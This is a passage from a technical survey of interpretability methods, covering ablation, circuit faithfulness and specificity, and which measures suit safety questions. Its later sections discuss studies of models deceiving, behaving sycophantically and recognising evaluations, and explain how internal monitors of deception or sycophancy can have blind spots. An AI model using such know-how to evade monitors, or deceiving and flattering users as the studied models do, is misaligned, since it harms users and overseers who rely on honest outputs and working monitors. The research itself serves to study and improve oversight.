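| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the drops for the top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop for the 20 random heads was ($p < 10^{-8}$). In another test, Kendiukhov made ten heads attend equally to every gene. Doing this to the top ten heads changed the model's output logits 23 times as much as doing it to ten random heads, but the AUROC fell only when the random heads were changed. Kendiukhov concludes that the useful information is spread redundantly across the network.

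Some of the results suggest that the ablated parts had no path to the score, rather than that they were redundant. Zeroing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, and so did zeroing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15. Redundancy would normally leave at least a small change. The baseline of 0.704 equals the AUROC for attention weights in layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance as the main layer. If the ablation experiments also used those weights, nothing later in the network could affect the result.

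Many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late in the network to change the attention in layer 13, since attention matched the regulatory database best in layer 15. A random set would include more heads from early layers, which can change it. The large change in logits does not rule out this explanation, because late heads can still affect the logits, which come at the end of the network. A better test would compare the top-ranked heads with random heads from the same layers, or score the model's final output.

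The harm from random heads was also small and inconsistent. Zeroing 10 random heads lowered the AUROC by 0.003 and zeroing 20 lowered it by 0.007, but zeroing 50 had no significant effect ($p = 0.35$). In a smaller experiment, one of three random draws caused a significant drop. The result for 20 heads may therefore depend on which heads were drawn.

When an ablation has little effect, redundancy is a possible explanation, but it needs testing. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. They ablated six heads at a time, chosen by the size of their contribution to the residual stream, by their direct effect on the output, or by both together. This lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 0.007 to 0.015. They suggest that other parts of the model compensated,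 but leave this for future work. Holding the later parts at their original outputs during the ablation would test this explanation. If the F1 score still fell only slightly, the better explanation would be that many heads each contribute a little.

### Interactions that cancel out

As a general check for interactions, Kendiukhov suggests comparing the total effect of a set of components with the sum of their separate effects. In patching data from another single-cell model, scGPT, the gap exceeded its margin of error in 10 of 16 comparisons. The median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect, so rankings based on single components could be badly wrong there.

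A small gap is less informative because gaps of opposite sign can cancel. In the network at the start of this section, the total effect is 3 and the five noising losses add up to 3.1, a gap of only −0.1. Noising $P$ and $B$ together causes a loss of 1, but their separate losses add up to only 0.1, a gap of +0.9. For $K$ and $V$, the joint loss is 1 and the separate losses add up to 2, a gap of −1. Testing each suspected pair on its own reveals both gaps.

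## When is a set of components necessary, sufficient or specific to a task?

Ablating two components together can reveal an interaction that ablating each one separately would not, and the same holds for larger sets. A circuit is a set of components or of the connections between them (edges). Researchers test a circuit by keeping or ablating the whole set at once.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

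Let $G$ be the whole network, $C$ the proposed circuit and $G \setminus C$ everything outside it. Researchers usually judge a circuit on three criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Ablate $G \setminus C$ and compare the output with the intact network's |
| Completeness | The circuit leaves out nothing relevant | Ablate $C$ and check that the behaviour fails |
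| Minimality | The circuit contains nothing superfluous | Report the circuit's share of all edges, $\lvert C \rvert / \lvert G \rvert$ |

Faithfulness in this sense is isolation sufficiency, and the usual completeness test measures how necessary the whole circuit is. The minimality ratio measures only the circuit's size, and a small circuit can still contain a useless edge.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the network's, and "sufficiency" for the circuit's accuracy. A circuit that always picks the right answer, but with much less confidence than the network, would have perfect accuracy despite a high KL divergence.

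Wang and colleagues introduced a stricter version of completeness in their IOI work. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the circuit $C$ and the full network $G$ should give similar outputs after any subset $K$ of the circuit is removed from both, leaving $C \setminus K$ and $G \setminus K$. This is the test of faithfulness when $K$ is empty, and it is close to the removal test when $K$ is the whole circuit, because the rest of the network should then do no better than a fully ablated one. Chen and colleagues use the removal test because a circuit of 20 components has over a million subsets, and testing a small sample of them can be unreliable.

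### Why the smallest faithful circuit is incomplete

The isolation and removal tests can favour different circuits. Chen and colleagues derive this from the AND, OR and additive gates described earlier. We assume here that every gate acts directly on the output.

In the isolation test, only the circuit's edges work. An AND gate then needs all its edges in the circuit, while an OR gate needs only one. In the removal test, only the edges outside the circuit work. Losing one edge is enough to stop an AND gate, but an OR gate stops only when it has lost them all. An additive gate loses something with each missing edge, so both tests require all of its edges. It follows that:

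- the smallest faithful circuit has every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR gate;
- the smallest complete circuit has every OR edge, every additive edge and one edge from each AND gate.

For example, let the output be $(A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) + (A_3 \text{ OR } A_4)$, which is 2 in the intact network:

| Inputs in the circuit | Output with the circuit alone | Output with the circuit ablated |
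|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

Each three-input circuit passes one test perfectly and fails the other. A search that favors small circuits that work alone will therefore tend to leave out backups, which are OR inputs. Checking minimality by dropping one part at a time makes this worse. In the four-input circuit, dropping either $A_3$ or $A_4$ alone doesn't change the isolated output, so each looks superfluous.

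### Working alone and restoring a run

Isolation sufficiency is easy to confuse with restoration sufficiency. Write $\bar{C}$ for the components outside the circuit. The two experiments are

$$\text{isolation: } m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(\bar{C} = \bar{c}_{\text{corrupted}})), \qquad \text{restoration: } m(x_{\text{corrupted}} \mid do(C = c_{\text{clean}})).$$

In the isolation test, the circuit must compute its own activations while all other components stay at their corrupted values. In the restoration test, the experimenter supplies the circuit's activations from an intact clean run, and the other components can change in response.

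A set can pass the restoration test and fail the isolation test. Suppose $A = x$, $B = A$ and the output is $B$, with $x = 1$ on the clean prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. Restoring $B$ to its clean value gives the full output of 1. Isolating $B$ holds $A$ at 0, so $B$ and the output are also 0.

The opposite can also happen. Let $A = x$, $D = x$ and $N = -A$, and let the output be $A + N + D$, which is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ on the clean prompt. With $N$ and $D$ held at 0, $A$ alone gives 1, the same as the intact network. Restoring $A$ in the corrupted run gives 0, because $N$ becomes $-1$ and cancels it. $A$ isn't necessary either, since ablating it also sets $N$ to 0, and $D$ still contributes 1.

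In an appendix, the survey by Barez and colleagues defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, which is isolation. But the test it gives is to patch the component's clean activation into a corrupted run, which is restoration. In the two-step chain above, $B$ would pass this test without meeting the definition. The survey's main text uses isolation for both the definition and the scoring formula.

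### An isolated circuit in a protein model

*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports an isolation test on ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine. Given a sequence with its first amino acid hidden, the model usually predicts methionine, even for proteins that start with a different one.

The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that still made this prediction. When they ablated the other components only at the hidden position, two attention heads were enough, one in the first layer and one in the last. The early head alone produced methionine in 50% of sequences, the late head alone in 5%, and the two together in all of them. Adding the two heads' separate outputs, without letting the early head influence the late one, produced it in only 15%. The pair was therefore sufficient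 partly because of the connection between the heads.

The result also depended on how much of the network the researchers ablated. When they ablated components at every position, the most common minimal set became three early MLP blocks plus the attention half of the last layer. The late head reads from a marker at the start of the sequence, and in the easier test the full model was still processing that marker, so the two heads were not working alone.

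The isolated circuit predicted methionine at the first position more strongly than the full model did. But it also predicted methionine at 41% of the internal positions tested, where the full model never did. In the full model, other components favour other amino acids at those positions and outweigh the circuit. The circuit is therefore sufficient for predicting methionine at the start, but not for predicting it only at the start. A test confined to first positions would not have shown this difference.

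Jedryszek and Crook also ran a restoration test on the late head. They took its activations from sequences where the model predicted methionine and inserted them into sequences made of one repeated amino acid. This did not restore the methionine prediction in any of the repeated sequences. They tested only one head, so restoring the whole circuit might still work.

### Passing every test without belonging to one task

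Even a circuit that is faithful, complete and minimal may not be specific to its task. Suppose a network's score is $E \times A$ on one task and $E \times B$ on another, and all three components equal 1. On the first task, the set $\{E, A\}$ scores 1 by itself, the network scores 0 without it, and both components are needed. Yet ablating either task's circuit, $\{E, A\}$ or $\{E, B\}$, reduces the score on both tasks to 0.

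In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models for this problem. The models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of a single-prompt circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task circuit $S$:

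$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert S \cap C_i \rvert}{\lvert C_i \rvert}.$$

They then set the task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. For necessity, they compared the drop with that from a matched random set, using the formula given earlier. For specificity, they compared it with the drop from ablating other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_T^U$ is the loss of accuracy on task $T$ after ablating the circuit for task $U$, the specificity gap is

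$$\text{gap}(T) = \Delta_T^T - \text{average of } \Delta_T^U \text{ over the other tasks } U.$$

A gap near zero means the other tasks' circuits matter about as much to $T$ as its own. The researchers repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the units, and with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, and RelP changes the rules for computing the gradient.

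| Circuit made of | Scored by | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. The RelP gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The gaps for the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. These patterns held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

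### How far to trust these scores

The necessity figures for heads and MLP blocks are less reliable than they look. Gemma 2 2B Instruct has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 23 of them. Only about three blocks remain outside the circuit, so no random set drawn from there can match it in both size and type. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. Ablating a comparison set may do less damage simply because the set contains fewer MLP blocks.

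Large circuits also overlap simply because of their size. In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the circuit for easy ARC questions also consists of about 23 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 share at least 20, so a gap near zero is almost inevitable. The Llama and Qwen models also support the finding. Their circuits for different tasks overlapped much less, but their EAP-IG gaps were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

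Two tasks had low necessity scores for other reasons. On true-or-false logic, Gemma 2 2B got only 51% of the test prompts right, so ablation could hardly lower its accuracy. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, apparently because the recurring neurons were not the ones that determine which name the model outputs.

A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B supports this explanation. It used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents each activation with a few active "features" from a large set. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. A circuit built from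 what most prompts share can therefore omit the parts that produce the answer.

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had about a tenth as many units, but their average reuse was only 17.3%. That was higher than the 9.4% for neurons but far below the figures for heads and MLP blocks, which were over 90% on every task.

The researchers also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one used, counting only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. The components exclusive to addition were more specific to their task, since ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

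In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads, in layer 15, directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems and 47% to the names in IOI. It seems to collect whatever information the prompt makes relevant, which would make it important to many tasks without being specific to any.

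### When the method matters more than the task

The two scoring methods often disagreed about which components belonged in a circuit. Their scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Overlap was higher between circuits that the same method found for different tasks, at 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP.

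Changing the method therefore changed a circuit more than changing the task did. The methods may disagree partly because RelP treats attention weights as constants. RelP's scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, while EAP-IG's scores can include it. EAP-IG also selected more components from early layers.

Parts selected for their high scores may also fail to work together. Li and Subramani did not test whether their circuits could do the tasks alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test for EAP-IG on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must continue it. In Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG circuits had an average accuracy of 2%, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, a greedy search, had 88%. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form a connected route from input to output.

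### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that the same method finds on different inputs reflect different mechanisms. They drew the words to be copied from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used a mixed set as a control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

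These circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each circuit retained at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy when run alone on its own band. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less.

The circuits were far from identical, though. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average edge overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches of the same band. Even so, the circuits' performance on data from another search of the same band was within 2% of their performance on their own data.

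The edges that ACDC found for only one band are not necessarily specialised for it. Alone, they gave an accuracy of 0%. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where ACDC had found them and by 0.733 on the others, so they were almost equally useful on every band. Most were also unstable. Across the five models, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of three searches.

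Adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the same gap in the four larger models. Since either addition works, the network probably has several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps. Many circuits can be both necessary and sufficient for the same task, so passing both tests does not show that a circuit is the only mechanism for its task.

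The way researchers isolate a circuit can hide these differences. Many keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them, so they in effect test a larger circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping only the edges common to all conditions gave an accuracy of about 0.12. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components raised it by 0.85.

A circuit's measured performance also depends on the replacement value. The circuits worked well when the edges outside them carried activations from corrupted prompts. When those edges carried average activations instead, accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across models, and when they carried zeros, it fell to near chance in the larger models. A claim that a circuit works alone therefore needs to specify what the experimenter kept and what replaced the rest.

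### Controls that can show specificity

To show that a circuit belongs to one task, a researcher has to measure its effect on other tasks. Barez and colleagues propose a score that divides the circuit's effect on the target task by the sum of its effects on all the tasks tested:

$$\text{specificity}(C, T) = \frac{\lvert s(C, T) \rvert}{\sum_{U} \lvert s(C, U) \rvert},$$

where $s(C, U)$ is the average change in performance on task $U$ when someone ablates $C$, and the sum includes $T$. A circuit that harms every task equally scores 1/2 with one comparison task and 1/6 with five, so the score means little without the number of tasks. The effects also need a common scale, because a loss of 1 in the logit difference may be trivial for one task and decisive for another.

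This score compares one circuit's effects on several tasks, so a circuit can look specific to a task that fails easily under any damage. Li and Subramani's gap avoids that problem by comparing several circuits' effects on one task, but a circuit that affects every task can then look specific to one. Suppose that ablating one circuit lowers performance on each of two tasks by 60 points, and ablating a second circuit lowers it by 10 points on each. The first task has a gap of $60 - 10 = 50$ points, although neither circuit is specific to either task.

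This is a concern because circuits differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit for the question about colours has about 6,900 neurons, while the one for hard ARC questions has about 170. Averaging the gap over all the tasks helps with this. In the example, the second task's gap is $10 - 60 = -50$, so the average is 0. The average gaps of 27 to 29 points for neuron circuits are therefore better evidence of specificity than any single task's gap.

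The comparison tasks should be ones that the model does well, and some should share the target task's format. If a circuit for multiple-choice science questions is also necessary for multiple-choice questions about colours, it may handle the answer letters rather than the science. Ablating the shared and exclusive parts separately then shows which parts, if any, are specific to the target task. In the network with scores $E \times A$ and $E \times B$, ablating $A$ destroys performance on only the first task, ablating $B$ on only the second, and ablating $E$ on both.

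Isolation tests also need a comparison. The researcher can run the isolated circuit on inputs that should not produce the behaviour, a test that revealed the protein circuit's excess methionine. The researcher can also run the circuit on other tasks to see whether it performs those too.

A finding of "no specificity" is convincing only if the test could have detected specificity. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, direct ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The researchers' procedure found that the two rules' circuits differed in both structure and function. On the copying task, the procedure could reliably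 detect an advantage on a circuit's own frequency band only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so weaker specialisation remains possible.

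## Which measure answers which question in safety work?

People who work on AI safety usually score a component because they have a decision to make. They may want to remove the component, act on it, monitor it, or explain something the model did. Five questions cover most of these cases, and each needs a different measure:

| Question | Measure | What a positive result shows | What a null result leaves open |
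|---|---|---|---|
| Will removing or editing this part remove an unwanted behaviour? | Ablating the whole group, with a search for backups | The behaviour weakens on the tested prompts | A backup may have taken over |
| Can acting here produce or correct a behaviour? | Denoising, or steering at several strengths | This place offers a usable handle | A stronger or wider intervention may work |
| Is this a good place for a monitor? | Looking for cases where the behaviour occurs without the signal | The monitor has a blind spot | There may be blind spots nobody has tried |
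| What did this decision rest on? | Noising and denoising between matched inputs | A difference between the inputs reached the decision through this part | The part may carry something both inputs share |
| How should responsibility be shared among parts? | Shapley values | The part's average contribution across combinations | Large contributions may have cancelled |

### Finding a fact and changing it

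The best-known case of mixing up two of these questions concerns stored facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", restored one clean activation, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

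Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the facts. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block so that the subject's name retrieves a new fact. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the facts in a standard test.

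*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this success was evidence that the facts were stored there, and found that the tracing effect for a fact at a given layer barely predicted how easily the fact could be changed there. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing shows where to edit, tracing effect and editing success should be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

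Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them led to the same conclusion.

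They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing shows where information travels in a normal run, while editing depends on where new information can enter, so correct tracing results can still be a poor guide to editing.

Later work has found that the link depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across layers in LLaDA. Dream showed no such match, even though tracing, gradients and ablation agreed closely on where it recalls facts. Several methods can therefore agree on where a model recalls a fact without showing where to edit it.

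The layer where a method locates a fact can also change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for a prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower "is in the middle of" a city, to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third phrasing. Researchers rarely know the true location. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another measures only their agreement, and it provides a test model in which the knowledge's location is known.

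### Three claims about refusal

Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to distinguish three claims that researchers can easily confuse. Let $h$ be the activation at some layer, $\tilde{h}$ a replacement for it, and $y$ the outcome (1 for refusing, 0 for complying).

| Claim | In symbols | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal can be read here | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | This layer computes refusal |
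| Acting here changes refusal | $p(y \mid do(h = \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$ | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
| On this prompt, this would have changed refusal | $y(x_0) = 0$ but $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = 1$ | The same change would work on other prompts |

An average rise in refusals supports the second claim but not the third, because the intervention may also have turned some refusals into harmful answers. Finding those cases requires rerunning each prompt.

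### Removing a behaviour

Developers would like to remove behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. They found that, before the model settles on an answer, a small set of attention heads carries the opinion to the last token. Ablating these heads one after another removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely affected accuracy on the same questions when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

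Since accuracy held up, the result supports the practical claim that removing these heads reduces this kind of sycophancy on questions like these. The researchers ranked the heads by how much ablating each one alone helped. A backup head that becomes active only when the others are gone would rank low or not appear at all. One way to look for such a head is conditional co-ablation, which repeats the single ablations after removing the first group.

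If ablating one part leaves a behaviour unchanged, that is weak evidence that the behaviour does not depend on that part. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies sparse-autoencoder features linked to a model's personas, avoids ablation because several features may carry the same signal. Ablating all the parts that carry the signal together deals with this problem if the researcher has found them all.

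Even a large drop after an ablation does not show that the knowledge behind a behaviour is gone, because an ablation changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Edits to the weights can also leave knowledge in place, and *LACUNA* cites several studies in which models recovered knowledge that training had supposedly removed.

### Producing or correcting a behaviour

Researchers use denoising or steering to find out whether intervening at a given point in the network can change a behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, and varying the multiple shows how the response grows.

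*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies both methods to deception. The researchers looked for the point in a model's reasoning where it commits to deceiving, and inserted activations from honest runs at selected heads. In every model, this suppressed deception more than inserting shuffled activations from deceptive runs did. In GPT-OSS-20B, on tasks unlike those used to choose the heads, honest activations had an effect of 77.3% and a shuffled control had an effect of 50.6%, so much of the effect may have come simply from disturbing those heads. Steering a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model towards honesty had a real but weak effect, lowering its average rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%.

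Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give strong evidence that a behaviour is not necessarily located where an intervention can control it. They took a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and chose the 16 whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding a fixed direction at these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads worked much less well ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

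They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits to the random heads now worked about as well as edits to the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as an edit that could use every head. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the fixed direction suited them better.

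A null result may mean that the intervention was too weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines whether models represent the difference between being tested and being used normally. Steering at a single layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017 in three models. Steering at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B changed the results on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not. The two experiments used different models, so the number of layers may not fully explain the difference, but the single-layer result alone would have been weak evidence that the signal was inactive.

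Steering can also change a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the researcher intended. If strengthening a model's "this is a test" direction makes it refuse more often, the extra refusals may not come from the model recognising a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that the steering direction may overlap with a direction that controls refusal. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first also adds 3 units along the second. Both awareness and refusal would then rise, even if neither influenced the other.

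### Two studies of sycophancy that ran both tests

Two studies from 2026 tested the same components for both necessity and sufficiency. In one, Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for heads that respond both to false statements and to users who hold false beliefs. Pandey tested restoration by denoising the heads and necessity by mean ablation, with random heads as controls:

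| Model | Restoration | Restoration, random heads | Necessity | Necessity, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey concludes that the heads are sufficient in all three models but necessary only in Mistral, and attributes the difference to redundancy in the larger models. The controls support a causal role for the heads, but "sufficient" is a strong word for restoring less than a fifth of the effect. Redundancy also doesn't fully explain the result for Llama-3.3-70B, because it predicts a necessity score near zero and the actual score is −20.1%, a sizeable change in the wrong direction.

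The other study is by Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*. They put Gemma-2-9B into 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and used instructions to give it one of three sycophantic personas: warm, flattering or conflict-avoiding. For each persona, they found the eight directions along which the residual stream differed most from its values under neutral instructions. Adding the persona's average shift along these directions to a neutral run tested sufficiency. For necessity, they removed directions from a persona run and calculated

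$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{removed}} - \text{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{full}} - \text{KL}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each KL term measures how much an intervention changes the model's next-token predictions. The subscripts stand for removing the persona's directions, removing the same number of random directions, and zeroing the entire layer.

| Persona | Sufficiency | Highest necessity |
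|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 | 0.063 |
| Flattering | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.40 | 0.012 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions can induce a persona but that the model does not depend on them, because it stores the information redundantly. They may be right, but the two columns use different scales. A sufficiency of 1 means reproducing the persona's full effect on behaviour, while a necessity of 1 means doing as much damage as zeroing a whole layer. If switching the persona off completely changed the predictions by 0.5 nats and zeroing the layer changed them by 10, even a perfect removal would have a necessity of only about 0.05. Measuring how far the removal moves the output back towards the neutral run would make the two columns comparable.

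### Choosing a place for a monitor

A monitor reads a signal inside the model and raises an alarm when the signal indicates a behaviour such as deception. This works only if the signal is present whenever the behaviour occurs. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can show that a signal accompanied the behaviour in the test examples. Like gradients and direct effects, probes do not show whether the behaviour could occur without the signal.

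One test is to neutralise the signal and check whether the behaviour still occurs. Another is to produce the behaviour in new ways and check whether the signal still appears. Chen, Ying and colleagues did something close to the second. On trivia questions without answer letters, eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer, a different set of heads turned the model away from its correct answer. A monitor on the original heads would have passed every test with stated opinions and could well have missed this kind of sycophancy. The ablation result may not hold for it either.

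Necessity is not enough to make a component worth monitoring either. A component may be essential to a behaviour but have the same output on every prompt, in which case monitoring it can't help predict when the behaviour will occur.

The signal can also be present without the behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, rewritten prompts disrupted the model's answers, but a probe for whether a prompt came from a test kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Pandey found that sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights and newer post-training. Yet the overlap between the top 72 heads for sycophancy and the top 72 for false statements fell only from 57 to 51. An alarm based on such a signal might help detect that the model has registered a false claim, but it would often be wrong about whether the model will agree with the claim.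 Pandey's probes transferred from sycophancy to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey considers this too low for a working monitor.

### Explaining one decision

Noising and denoising between matched inputs can show what a particular decision rested on. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides software for doing this with reward models, which score answers and whose scores developers use to train assistants. A reward model ends in a single weight vector $w_r$ instead of an unembedding matrix, so the reward is

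$$r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b_r,$$

where $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final residual stream and $b_r$ is a constant. The natural inputs are two answers to one question, of which the model prefers one. The software offers noising, denoising and zero ablation, with the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input. Only noising and denoising test what the choice rests on, since zero ablation also gives a high score to a component that adds the same amount to both rewards.

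Nadaf compared the effect of noising each component with its direct contribution to the reward, using 64 attention and MLP blocks in each of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The rank correlations between the two measures averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. For a choice about helpfulness, the last MLP block had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60, but noising it had almost no effect. Noising the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.31. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to the network compensating for changes to late blocks.

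That cannot explain the result for the last MLP block, because only the final normalisation and the reward vector come after it. Swapping its output at the final position should change the reward by roughly the difference between its two direct contributions. One possible cause is that the answers differ in length, so their final positions did not line up. The large effect of the first block may also be due more to the mismatch between the answers than to helpfulness, since two answers with different wording are much less closely matched than two IOI prompts. The correlations come from only one pair of answers for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety, so they support running both measures more than they show how often the measures disagree.

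A second matched input can make the explanation more specific. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared two prompts. In one, the user's opinion changed the model's answer from D to B. The other contained no opinion, but they swapped the labels so that B was correct. They patched activations from the original prompt into both. Late heads had similar effects in both ($r = 0.85$), which suggests that they retrieve whatever answer the model is going to give. Some earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Without the second prompt, both groups of heads would have looked like sycophancy heads.

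### Sharing out responsibility

Shapley values suit questions about shares, such as how much of a harmful behaviour to assign to each of several interacting parts. They are less useful for predicting the effect of removing one part, and a value of zero can be seriously misleading.

Suppose that either $A$ or $B$ alone produces an unwanted behaviour, but that they cancel when both are running. The behaviour scores 0 with neither, 1 with either one, and 0 with both. The Shapley value of $A$ is then

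$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (0 - 1)\big] = 0,$$

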